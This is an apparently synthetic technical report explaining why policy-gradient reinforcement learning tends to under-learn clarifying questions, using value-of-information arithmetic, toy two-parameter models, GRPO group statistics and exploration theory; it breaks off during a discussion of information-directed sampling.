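# Why policy-gradient training under-learns information-seeking behaviour such as clarifying questions

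## The question and the concepts it needs

A clarifying question is one that an assistant asks its user before acting, because the request leaves out something the assistant needs to know. Suppose a user tells a travel assistant to "book the morning flight" on a day with two morning flights, at 7:10 and 10:40, and the assistant books the 7:10 without asking. It may have guessed right, but if it had asked, a one-line reply would have told it which flight the user wanted.

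Language models often guess like this when a task is underspecified, meaning that the request omits something needed to do it as the user wants. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) shows GPT-4 and Gemini, two leading models of that time, answering a question about "football" by assuming one meaning of the word.

Training may be part of the cause. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever preceded a high reward. A clarifying question brings no immediate reward, and helps later only if the user replies and the model then acts better because of the reply. The question for this report is whether policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, systematically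 undervalues such actions.

### How policy-gradient training works

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Policy-gradient training repeatedly adjusts those probabilities. Each time, it samples a batch of rollouts from the model, which are complete episodes, such as a whole conversation that ends in a booking. It scores each rollout and subtracts a baseline, roughly the score expected from the model in that situation, to get the advantage. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable.

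Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the most common version of the update as an average, over the sampled steps, of

∇ log π(a | s) × A

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to action a in situation s. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the model's parameters to make that action more likely, and A is the estimated advantage. The formula has no term for why an action worked or for predicting what a user would say if asked. This makes the method model-free, meaning that it learns what to do directly from rewards. Planning, by contrast, means choosing an action by predicting its consequences with a model of the environment or the user.

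Schulman and colleagues built proximal policy optimization (PPO) on this formula. They wanted to use each batch of rollouts for several updates, but with the plain formula this often produced destructively large changes to the policy. PPO therefore clips the objective, which removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction, typically 20 per cent, from its old value. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the unclipped one −0.39. PPO's baseline comes from a second learned function, the value function, which estimates the reward still to come from each point in the episode.

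*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a related method that needs less compute because it drops the value function. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt (64 in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments), subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the model attempts a booking eight times and gets it right four times, with a reward of 1 for each right attempt and 0 for each wrong one. The average and the standard deviation are both 1/2, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the effect as making the model more like the answers marked as correct and less like the others. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the reward supplies no gradient for that prompt,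 as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. The Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train the widely known reasoning models described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

Both algorithms face the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which earlier actions contributed to a later reward. The problem is hardest with an outcome reward, which is given only for the final result. GRPO then gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, whether the token belongs to a useful question, a pleasantry or the booking itself, and relies on averages over many rollouts to separate their effects. PPO's value function could in principle distinguish between tokens within a rollout, but *DeepSeekMath* points out that a value function accurate at every token may be hard to train when only the last token receives a score.

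### Hidden intent and belief

In the flight booking, unlike in a mathematics exercise, the assistant cannot see the fact that determines its reward. This makes the booking a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a POMDP as a set of possible states, a set of actions and a set of observations, together with a rule for how the state changes, a rule for how likely each observation is given the state and the action, a reward function, and a discount on later rewards. In the flight case, the hidden state is the flight the user has in mind. The actions are to ask, to book the 7:10 or to book the 10:40, and the observation is the user's reply.

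This setup treats the user as part of the environment, which needs some justification. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) starts from a richer model, the assistance game, in which the user and assistant are two players with a shared goal that only the user knows at the start. The paper relies on an earlier result that once the user's behaviour is fixed, finding the assistant's best policy amounts to solving a POMDP. In training, a user simulator usually supplies that fixed behaviour. The simulator is a program, typically another language model, that is told what the "user" wants and answers accordingly.

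An agent that cannot see the state can still hold a belief, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible hidden facts. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) update this belief by Bayes' rule. They multiply the old probability of each intent by the probability that a user with that intent would have said what this user said, then rescale the results so that they sum to one.

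Suppose the assistant's belief is 1/2 for each flight. If it asks "7:10 or 10:40?" and hears "the early one", its belief in the 7:10 rises to 1. Suppose it instead asks a vaguer question, whether the user has anything on before noon, and hears "no". If users who want the 10:40 give this answer nine times in ten, and users who want the 7:10 give it three times in ten, the assistant's belief in the 10:40 rises to 3/4.

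A language model need not contain such a table of probabilities. Zou and colleagues treat the belief mainly as an abstraction for analysing what the agent in effect takes to be true. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make the belief explicit by having a language model propose a small set of candidate intents and score how well each fits the conversation.

### What a question is worth

Ronald Howard's 1966 paper "Information Value Theory" gave the standard measure of the value of information. In his example, a company is bidding for a construction contract that goes to the lowest bidder, and it must decide how much to pay to learn the lowest rival bid in advance. Howard first computes the expected profit from the best bid the company could make without that information. He then computes the expected profit if the company could learn the rival bid before choosing its own, averaged over the possible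 rival bids. The value of the information is the second figure minus the first. This is the most the company should pay, and it is zero for any news that would leave the company's bid unchanged.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same subtraction to assistants. V(b) is the expected reward of the best action under belief b. A question's value is the average of V over the beliefs the possible replies would produce, minus V(b). Its net value is that value minus c, a penalty for the user's time and effort. The assistant should ask only if some question's net value is above zero.

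For the two flights, let both readings be equally likely, a right booking be worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Guessing yields 1/2. Asking, and then using the reply, yields 1 − c. So the question is worth 1/2 − c, and the assistant should ask unless the bother to the user exceeds half the value of a right booking. Small changes to the case move that figure a good deal:

| Situation | Book at once | Ask first | Net worth of asking |
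|---|---|---|---|
| Both flights equally likely, clear reply | 1/2 | 1 − c | 1/2 − c |
| Nine users in ten want the 7:10, clear reply | 0.9 | 1 − c | 0.1 − c |
| Both equally likely, only the vaguer question about the morning | 1/2 | 0.8 − c | 0.3 − c |
| Both equally likely, but the assistant ignores the reply | 1/2 | 1/2 − c | −c |
| Both equally likely, and the user can correct a wrong booking at cost k | 1 − k/2 | 1 − c | k/2 − c |

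The value of a question also depends on the stakes. Dong and colleagues test their method on a guessing game in which naming the right animal is worth 1, and on a medical version in which the right diagnosis is worth 10. A question that raises the chance of success by the same amount in both is worth ten times as much in the medical version, before subtracting any penalty for asking.

The row in which the assistant ignores the reply falls outside Howard's definition, which assumes a decision maker who uses the information optimally. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures a question's value under the current policy, which is how much the question raises the expected reward of the agent as it now behaves. The paper estimates this value by running the same agent from the same point in a conversation, sometimes with the question inserted and sometimes without, and comparing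 the results. For the assistant that ignores replies, the value of information before costs is still 1/2, while the value under its current policy is zero. Policy-gradient training learns from the model's own rollouts, so it can observe only the value under the current policy.

Information gain measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty about the user, while value of information measures how much the answer improves the decision. In an example from Huang and colleagues, two flights are on the same airline but arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers may yield high information gain but no value, while asking about an arrival deadline can decide the booking.

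### Which actions count as information-seeking

Asking the user a question is the clearest example, but the same reasoning applies to any action whose benefit comes from what the agent learns. A probe is such an action directed at the environment instead of the user. For example, a coding agent might run a program before editing it, or a research agent might open a document to see whether it is relevant. Zou and colleagues group queries and tool calls together for this reason, as actions that determine which observations the agent gets next.

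Tentative moves are less obvious. An assistant can act on its best guess partly to see how the user reacts. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues build this into their calculation. In their scheme the value of acting includes the immediate reward plus what the assistant can expect to gain by acting again after a correction, minus the cost of that correction. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a case from the building game Minecraft, in which their assistant built the walls of a house too tall. The human player broke one block, and the assistant took the hint and removed the others at that height. (Whether the walls were an experiment or just a mistake hardly matters to the arithmetic, since the correction carried the information either way.)

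The last row of the table shows when a tentative move is better than a question. If correcting a wrong booking is no more trouble for the user than answering a question, the assistant does better to book first, because half the time no correction is needed. A non-refundable ticket makes k large, so asking first is better. "Too little asking" therefore means acting at once when the benefit of an available question would have outweighed the trouble of answering it, even allowing for the chance to correct a mistake later. It can't be defined as asking fewer than some fixed number of questions.

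### Three explanations of too little asking

One explanation is that the reward never includes the benefit of asking a question. Developers often derive rewards from human annotators' comparisons of candidate replies, and Zhang and colleagues observe that annotators usually see the conversation so far and rank options for the next turn only. An annotator who compares "Which flight, 7:10 or 10:40?" with "Done, you're on the 7:10" never sees the booking that the question would have led to. Zhang and colleagues "speculate" that this causes the failure to ask. Laidlaw and colleagues argue more firmly that aiming for highly rated single replies discourages clarifying questions. If this explanation is complete, the policy gradient is correctly optimizing the wrong reward, and scoring complete conversations should fix most of the problem.

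Zou and colleagues instead attribute the problem to learning. In the tasks they study, the reward depends on the final result, so it can reflect the benefit of a good question, but training fails to find that benefit. They argue that an agent that uses replies poorly scores about the same whether or not it asked well. Good questions then get little credit, and an agent that asks few of them gets little practice in using replies. They call this "information self-locking". Similarly, Laidlaw and colleagues believe PPO struggles in Minecraft because it has to learn to predict the user's goal and to act on that prediction at the same time, from very noisy rewards. On this view, a reward that covers the whole conversation is not enough, and better credit assignment, or a separate mechanism for belief or planning, should help even if the final reward stays the same.

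Questions may also burden users enough that few are worth asking, in which case some of the apparent under-asking is not an error. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues come closest to arguing this, for one setting. Using their method, they find that when users can easily correct an answer afterwards, asking a question is often no better than acting now and being corrected later. But they don't defend current models, whose reasoning about when to clarify they find poor. Dong and colleagues give the general rule that the expected improvement must justify the user's time and effort, but they don't claim that few questions meet it. An agent that planned perfectly under the same burden would test this explanation, because it would also seldom ask if the explanation were right.

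## What the policy gradient credits when an agent asks

Policy-gradient training discourages asking because an assistant that has not yet learned to use replies gains nothing from them. The delay between a question and its reward does no systematic harm in the basic form of the policy gradient.

### Delay without discounting

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm in the family that includes PPO and GRPO. Its update follows from a short derivation. Let J be the expected reward, which is the reward R of every possible rollout multiplied by the rollout's probability P and added up. A change in the model's parameters changes P and leaves R alone, so

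∇J = Σ R × ∇P = Σ P × (R × ∇ log P)

The second form is an average over rollouts that the model samples itself, so training can estimate it by running the model. P is a product of the model's probability for each of its actions and the user's probability for each reply. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the user's terms drop out because the user's behaviour does not depend on the model's parameters. That leaves

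∇J = average over rollouts of Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) × Gₜ

Here hₜ is the conversation up to step t, and Gₜ is all the reward from step t to the end. (Gₜ can replace R because an action has no effect on rewards that came before it.)

Suppose the assistant asks about the flight, hears "the early one" and books the 7:10. The formula multiplies the question's term by 1 − c and the booking's term by 1. It has no factor that shrinks with the number of turns between an action and the reward. When an episode has a single reward at the end, Williams multiplies the terms of every time step by the same number, and he proves that this update is an unbiased estimate of the gradient. So if a question raises the final reward by 0.4 on average, the average update towards asking is the same whether the booking follows in the next turn or forty turns later.

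Subtracting a baseline does not change this. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that because the probabilities of all the actions in a situation sum to one, any number that multiplies all their gradients equally contributes zero on average. The baseline makes the estimate less noisy without biasing it towards asking or guessing.

Discounting favours guessing over asking. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, multiplies a reward that arrives k steps later by γᵏ. Developers use it to reduce noise, and *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) bounds the resulting bias by a quantity proportional to 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and one step per turn, a question loses about one per cent of its later reward. If every token counts as a step and asking delays the booking by 100 tokens, the factor is 0.37. Asking is then worth less than guessing, which earns 1/2 immediately,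 even if the question carries no penalty and the agent uses the reply perfectly.

*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) gives an example of the same short-sightedness. An agent can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 two steps later. With γ = 1/2, training drives the probability of taking the smaller reward towards 1. The paper also examines common implementations, which discount later rewards but omit a second discount that the exact formula applies to later actions. In its two-step example, the agent must choose correctly twice to earn anything, much as an assistant must ask and then use the reply. The usual update multiplies the first action's gradient by γ but not the second's, so the agent learns the preparatory action more slowly. At γ = 1, this difference disappears and the update is the true gradient.

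PPO's value function can also cause early actions to get too little credit. PPO usually estimates advantages with a parameter λ that sets how much to rely on observed rewards rather than the value function, and *Reinforcement Learning* describes larger values of λ as less biased but noisier. If the value function is accurate, its estimate rises as soon as a useful reply arrives, and the question gets credit. If it predicts the same value at every token, a final reward 100 tokens later is multiplied by λ¹⁰⁰ in the question's advantage, which is about 0.006 for λ = 0.95. With an outcome reward, GRPO avoids both problems by giving every token the same advantage.

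### A learner with two parameters

The two-flight example shows what remains once delay is out of the way. Let the assistant ask with probability p. If it asks, it pays c and then books the right flight with probability q. If it doesn't ask, it is right half the time. Its expected reward is

J = (1 − p)/2 + p(q − c)

An assistant with q = 1/2 ignores the reply, and one with q = 1 always uses it correctly. Let p and q each be a sigmoid of its own parameter, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) and q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵇ), so that a and b are the log-odds of asking and of using the reply well. (Williams works out REINFORCE for units of this kind.) The slope of a sigmoid is p(1 − p), which gives the two gradients:

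- on asking, ∂J/∂a = p(1 − p)(q − c − 1/2)
- on using the reply, ∂J/∂b = p q(1 − q)

The bracket in the first line is the question's net value under the current policy. The net value of information is larger, at 1/2 − c, because it assumes q = 1. The difference is 1 − q, the probability that the assistant wastes the reply. If c = 0.05, asking gains 0.45 for an assistant with q = 1 but loses 0.05 for one with q = 0.5. The policy gradient therefore makes asking less likely whenever q is below 1/2 + c, even though the net value of information is positive for every c below 1/2.

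The gradient is correct here, because asking wastes the user's time under the assistant's current policy. But the update on asking does not count the reward the assistant could get later if it learned to use the reply. Huang and colleagues point out that misusing an answer can make a question harmful even when asking carries no penalty, which happens here when q < 1/2. They also note that training changes how well the agent does without asking, which changes the value of asking too. If nine users in ten want the 7:10 and the assistant has learned this, guessing gives an expected reward of 0.9, and training makes asking more likely only once q exceeds 0.9 + c.

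The factor p in the second gradient quantifies the loop that Zou and colleagues call self-locking. At p = 0.05, the assistant learns to use replies one twentieth as fast as it would if it always asked.

### Slow, but not a trap

The assistant starts at p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, and each update adds the exact gradient to a and b (a step size of 1). At c = 0.05, asking has a higher expected reward than not asking once q passes 0.55, so b must rise from 0 to about 0.2. Each update adds about 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125 to b, so this takes about 16 updates, during which the probability of asking barely changes. At c = 0.3, q must pass 0.8 before asking has the higher expected reward, and the probability of asking falls by more than half before then.

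| | c = 0.05 | c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Net value of information | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| Use of replies at which asking starts to pay | q = 0.55 | q = 0.8 |
| Steps until the pressure on asking reverses | about 16 | about 230 |
| Lowest probability of asking | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| Steps until the assistant asks half the time | about 150 | about 750 |

Asking recovers in both columns, and would from any starting p above zero as long as c is below 1/2. Both gradients contain the factor p, so as questions become rarer, the assistant learns more slowly to use replies, but the log-odds of asking also fall more slowly, in nearly the same proportion. The log-odds can therefore fall only by a limited amount before q reaches the threshold, about 0.8 in the second column. In this toy model, the exact policy gradient does learn to ask, but slowly.

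In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) found the same kind of slowness in a more general setting. They trained a small policy to pick the matching action in each of several contexts. For a component that currently succeeds with probability u, the policy gradient contains the factor u(1 − u), while supervised learning from correct examples has only 1 − u. The extra u appears because the policy generates its own training data. It creates saddle points, where learning almost stops although the policy is far from its best. An exact gradient eventually leaves them. For asking at p = 0.05, the two factors are 0.0475 and 0.95, so training on examples of good questions gives a gradient about twenty times as strong, before accounting for the small reward difference.

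The plateaus that Schaul and colleagues found became serious when contexts also shared parameters, so that progress on one context set back another. In a fifth of these runs, which started at low performance, progress per unit of training time fell at some point to 0.00001 or less. The toy assistant has no such interference, but a language model uses the same parameters for clear and ambiguous requests. Learning to answer clear requests immediately could plausibly suppress clarifying questions on ambiguous ones for a long time, although Schaul and colleagues did not test clarifying questions.

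### Groups in which nobody asks

The steps in the table assume the exact gradient, which an algorithm could compute only by averaging over unlimited rollouts. GRPO samples a finite group of N rollouts per prompt. If each rollout contains a question with probability p, the chance that the group contains none is (1 − p)ᴺ.

| Probability of asking | No question in 8 rollouts | No question in 64 rollouts |
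|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 2.3% | 83% | 23% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |

The toy assistant learns nothing about asking from a group in which no rollout asks a question. All eight rollouts made the same choice at that point, so they have the same gradient there. GRPO multiplies it by eight advantages that sum to zero, so the contributions cancel. The group also has no user replies to learn from. It may still look productive, with four right bookings and four wrong ones, but the update pushes the model towards the flight this user wanted, and a later prompt whose user wanted the other flight pushes it back.

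Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derived how often this kind of update happens. Let μ be the probability of any successful rollout and τ the probability of a rare kind of success. The chance that a group of N has mixed rewards, and so produces an update, but contains none of the rare successes is

(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

For the assistant at p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, the probability of a success that involved a question is τ = 0.025, and μ is 0.5. With N = 8, the formula gives an 81 per cent chance that a group changes the model without containing a success that involved a question.

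Training on those groups may also make the rare behaviour less likely. The toy model gives asking its own parameter, but a language model's probabilities for all possible next tokens must sum to one, so strengthening common successes can take probability from rare ones. Plyusov and colleagues simulated a policy with 128,000 actions, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of correct actions rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small fraction of them. In their experiments on mathematics problems, groups of eight gave better results than groups of two when the model had one attempt, but worse results when it had 256. This is consistent with the model losing rarer solutions, though none of those tasks involved asking a user.

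A different problem arises when guessing almost never works. If the agent guesses among a hundred equally likely flights without asking, all eight rollouts fail 92 per cent of the time, and every advantage is then zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the general probability that all N rollouts fail as (1 − success rate)ᴺ, and *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the problems where this is typical the "dead zone". A question is also worth most on these problems. If one rollout asks and succeeds while the other seven fail, GRPO's division by the standard deviation raises its advantage to √7, or about 2.6, so the model would quickly learn to ask if it ever produced a good question.

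Groups without questions are how the factor p shows up in a finite sample, so they don't reduce the expected update any further. Averaged over enough groups, the update still points in roughly the direction of the exact gradient. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports a run in which the model learned to ask, but only weakly. The starting model never asked when tested. One version, trained using GRPO with five rollouts per prompt and up to 300 updates, was rewarded only for the final answer and ended up asking on 8.7 per cent of ambiguous queries. Random sampling during training presumably produced a few questions for the reward to strengthen.

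### How slow learning can stop altogether

Noise is a larger obstacle in long episodes. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) attributes REINFORCE's high variance to its reliance on sampled outcomes, which reflect everything that happened in an episode as well as the action being credited. Suppose the user's replies raise the chance of a right booking from 50 to 60 per cent, with no penalty for asking. The assistant must ask about 24 questions before this gain equals the typical error in its average result. If it asks with probability p = 0.05, that takes about 480 rollouts. If the booking is part of a longer task in which everything else goes right one time in ten, the question raises overall success from 5 to 6 per cent, and the same calculation gives about 560 questions, or 11,000 rollouts.

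Before that much evidence accumulates, chance moves the policy. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) describes how a rare success that owes nothing to good reasoning gets an outsized advantage. Similarly, a sound question can be penalised because a careless booking followed it. If chance makes asking more common, the model soon collects enough questions to correct the mistake, but a chance fall in asking can persist. Once the rate has dropped to 0.1 per cent, only about one in 125 groups of eight rollouts contains a question, and the correction may not come before training ends.

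Training also tends to make models less random in general. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward itself causes this. If a model becomes so much more decisive that all its log-odds double, a 5 per cent chance of asking falls to 0.3 per cent, even if nothing in training showed that asking was worse. The assistant may therefore almost stop asking before it has learned how to use the answers.

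Many developers limit such drift with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The penalty's effect on asking depends on how often the starting model asked. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the best policy under this penalty as each action's starting probability multiplied by e^(value / β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one, where β is the penalty's strength. Suppose an assistant already uses replies perfectly and c = 0.05, so that asking is worth 0.45 more than guessing. If the starting model asked 5 per cent of the time, the best policy asks 83 per cent of the time at β = 0.1 but only 11 per cent at β = 0.5. If the starting model asked 0.1 per cent of the time, the best policy asks only 8 per cent of the time even at β = 0.1.

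Under the same formula, a question's probability never reaches zero if the starting model gave it any chance. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) likewise finds that, in a mathematical model of GRPO-style training with unreliable rewards, the penalty creates a stable resting point strictly between 0 and 1. So the penalty helps a model that starts out asking often to keep doing so, but makes it harder for one that rarely asks to learn to ask more.

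The penalty also keeps acting when the reward gives no guidance because all rollouts in a group score the same. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) shows that the penalty is then the only part of GRPO's objective left. Such groups persisted throughout that paper's training runs, which taught models to operate phone screens, and tended to become more common. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the penalty can dominate late in training, so the policy hardly changes. An assistant that still rarely asks questions at that point may keep doing so, even if it could now use the replies well. *Scaling Up RL* restored progress by periodically replacing the starting model in the penalty with a recent copy of the model being trained.

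## What exploration theory proves about paying for information

"Exploration" has two meanings in reinforcement learning, and clarifying questions involve both. During training, an assistant explores by trying questions to find out whether asking leads to higher rewards. During a conversation, it explores by asking, for example, which flight the user wants so it can book the right one. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng et al., 2020) calls the first kind "meta-exploration" and the second "task-exploration". Its experiments show that an agent that does too little meta-exploration may never learn good task-exploration.

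In one experiment, an agent has 100 steps to find treasure hidden somewhere on a circle of tall grass. It can search the circle, or it can climb a mountain in the middle, see the treasure from the top and walk straight to it. Climbing loses more reward per step but gives a higher total reward on average. Agents trained by three existing methods always learned to search the circle. Zintgraf and colleagues then added two bonuses during training, one for unfamiliar combinations of place and belief, and one for places where the agent's predictions were poor. With both bonuses, the agent learned to climb in all ten runs. Its reward rose while it searched the circle, then fell when it discovered the mountain top and stayed there. It learned to use the view only later. With only the bonus for unfamiliar combinations, it never learned to climb, because its beliefs early in training carried no information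 about the treasure.

A second experiment separates exploration from belief. A simulated robot must run either forwards or backwards, with equal probability, and learns which only by going some distance from its starting point. Zintgraf and colleagues gave one agent the exactly correct belief at every step, so that it had no inference left to learn. It still failed, with an average score of −3.0. With a bonus for unfamiliar combinations of place and belief, the same agent scored 824. An assistant could similarly understand every reply perfectly and still not learn to ask, if its training rollouts contained no questions. (Zintgraf and colleagues point out that very sparse rewards can also defeat methods that train a separate policy for gathering information, such as DREAM, which the next section describes.)

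### How slow an exact policy gradient can be

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, prove how weak the training signal can become when an agent explores badly. Their agent starts at one end of a chain of H + 2 states and earns a reward only at the other end. Each state offers four actions, one of which leads towards the reward. If the agent gives that action a probability below 1/4 in every state, the size of the gradient is at most

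(1/3)^(H/4)

At H = 600, roughly the shortest chain for which the theorem bounds the gradient, this bound is below 10⁻⁷¹, although the policy is far from optimal. The theorem applies to exact gradients for a policy whose parameters are the action probabilities themselves. A gradient estimated from sampled rollouts would almost always be exactly zero, because no rollout would reach the reward. Agarwal and colleagues note that methods designed to seek out unfamiliar states solve the chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length.

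Language models use a softmax policy, which turns a score for each action into a probability by exponentiating the scores and rescaling them to sum to one. Agarwal and colleagues prove that following the exact gradient eventually leads such a policy to the best one if every action in every state has its own score, the steps are small enough, and some training episodes start in each state. The last condition removes much of the exploration problem. For an assistant, some training conversations would have to start after the user had already answered a question, so the assistant could practise using replies without first having to ask.

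Even under this condition, "eventually" can be a very long time. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a problem with at most three actions per state. They start the policy with equal probabilities for all actions, start episodes equally often in every state, and use exact gradients. The number of updates needed is still at least

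(c₁/η) × |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

where η is the step size, |S| is the number of states, γ is the discount factor, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The horizon, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, appears in an exponent of an exponent.

The cause is a series of decisions that depend on one another. The number of updates needed to learn each key state is at least about the 1.5th power of the number needed for the key state two places earlier. Ignoring constants, if the first key state takes 1,000 updates, the third takes about 32,000, the fifth 5.6 million and the seventh 13 billion. The two-parameter assistant in the previous section has a much milder form of this dependence, since asking helps only after it has learned to use replies.

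A poor start can cause long delays even when there is only one decision to learn. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, study a bandit, a problem in which the agent repeatedly chooses among the same few actions (or "arms"), each with its own average reward. They prove that after t exact updates, the expected reward is within

1/(c² × t)

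of the best possible, where c is the lowest probability that the best action ever has during training. In their example, three actions pay 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that starts with probabilities of 5, 1 and 94 per cent is close to optimal after 100 updates. If the first two probabilities are swapped, so that the best action starts at 1 per cent and the second-best at 5 per cent, the policy takes more than 7,000 updates to escape from the second-best action.

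The policy gradient for each action's score is its probability times its reward minus the current average reward, that is, probability × (reward − average). At the worse starting point the average is about 0.15, so the second-best action's score rises more than four times as fast as the best action's. Once the second-best action dominates, the average is close to 0.9, so the best action's gradient is a small probability times an advantage of only 0.1. An assistant that makes good guesses more often than it asks good questions could go through the same sequence.

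The natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update, avoids much of this delay. For a softmax policy, the rescaling cancels the factors that slow learning when the agent rarely reaches a situation or rarely chooses an action. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, the number of updates this method needs does not depend on the number of states and grows only with the square of the horizon. With the same step size and c = 0.05, the two-parameter assistant would ask half the time after 9 updates instead of about 150. Li and colleagues count PPO among the methods based on the natural gradient and suggest that this helps explain PPO's practical success.

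An assistant trained on sampled rollouts may not get the full benefit. It has to estimate the advantage of using a reply, and it can't do so from rollouts that contain no replies. Faster updates also make it easier to settle on the wrong action after a few lucky samples. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that an algorithm that uses gradients sampled from the agent's own behaviour, and has no extra information, can't converge faster than a 1/t rate without some chance of failure.

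The plain softmax update is safer in this respect. *Small steps no more* (2025) shows that in a bandit it eventually finds the best action for any constant step size, even when it learns from sampled rewards. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends this to actions that share parameters through features, under certain conditions on those features. Both guarantees are about the limit, so they give little assurance about a training run of a few hundred updates, and neither covers conversations with several turns.

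### Maximizing reward over beliefs

An agent that perfectly maximizes its expected reward needs no curiosity bonus, because expected reward already includes the value of information. This idea has been in control theory since around 1960, when the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described "dual control", in which a controller's actions both steer a system and reveal how it behaves.

*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains the corresponding model in reinforcement learning, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. In this model, the agent's belief is part of the state. Each action earns the reward expected under the current belief, and each observation updates the belief by Bayes' rule. In the flight example, the best policy still asks when c is below 1/2, even though the reward includes no bonus for learning. Zintgraf and colleagues write that an optimal agent gives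 up reward to gather information if and only if doing so raises its expected long-term reward.

Adding a bonus for information can make an agent perform worse. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) discusses a known case in which an agent gets a bonus for observations it cannot predict, and gets stuck watching a television that changes channels at random. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) gives an example closer to an assistant's situation. A shop can show a customer any set of products, and the customer picks a favourite from the set. Showing everything is always best. But if the shop also gets a large enough bonus for learning the customer's full ranking, it will leave out the favourite to find out which product comes second.

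Training on reward alone can bring an agent close to the optimal policy in small problems. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained agents with memory across many prediction and bandit tasks and found that they behaved much like optimal ones (*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*).

Agents can also explore too much early in training. Lidayan and colleagues trained an agent with A2C, a policy-gradient method that uses a learned value function, to play a series of two-armed bandits. One arm gave a reward 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and the agent had ten pulls to find and use the better one. It explored too much at first and gradually learned to explore less. Policy gradients therefore don't push every agent towards too little exploration. An assistant that rarely asks has to learn to explore more, unlike a policy that starts out choosing nearly at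 random, which has to learn to explore less.

Exact planning over beliefs takes too much computation for most practical problems, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. If an assistant can ask ten questions, each with three possible replies, a five-turn conversation has 30⁵, or about 24 million, possible histories. Russo and Van Roy call computing the optimal policy, or even storing it, "generally infeasible". Researchers therefore use rules that need less computation, some of which fail to gather valuable information.

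### An action that is never the best one

Russo and Van Roy construct a bandit that isolates this failure. One of K actions, chosen at random, pays 1 every time, and the others pay 0. An additional action, action 0, pays 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the winning action. A payment of 1/14, for instance, shows that action 7 is the winner. Action 0 never pays more than 1/2, so it is never the best action, but taking it once reveals the winner.

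Two of the most popular bandit methods never take action 0. Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability that it is best, which is zero for action 0. Upper-confidence-bound methods choose the action with the highest plausible average reward. For action 0 this is at most 1/2, while an untried candidate might still give a reward of 1. Both methods therefore try the candidates one at a time, failing (K − 1)/2 times on average before they find the winner. The table compares the total reward lost relative to an agent that picks the winner from the start.

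| Number of candidates | Lost by trying candidates in turn | Lost by taking action 0 first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 0.97 |

Russo and Van Roy propose information-directed sampling, which chooses the action, or random mixture of actions, with the smallest value of

(expected loss this round)² / (information gained about which action is best)

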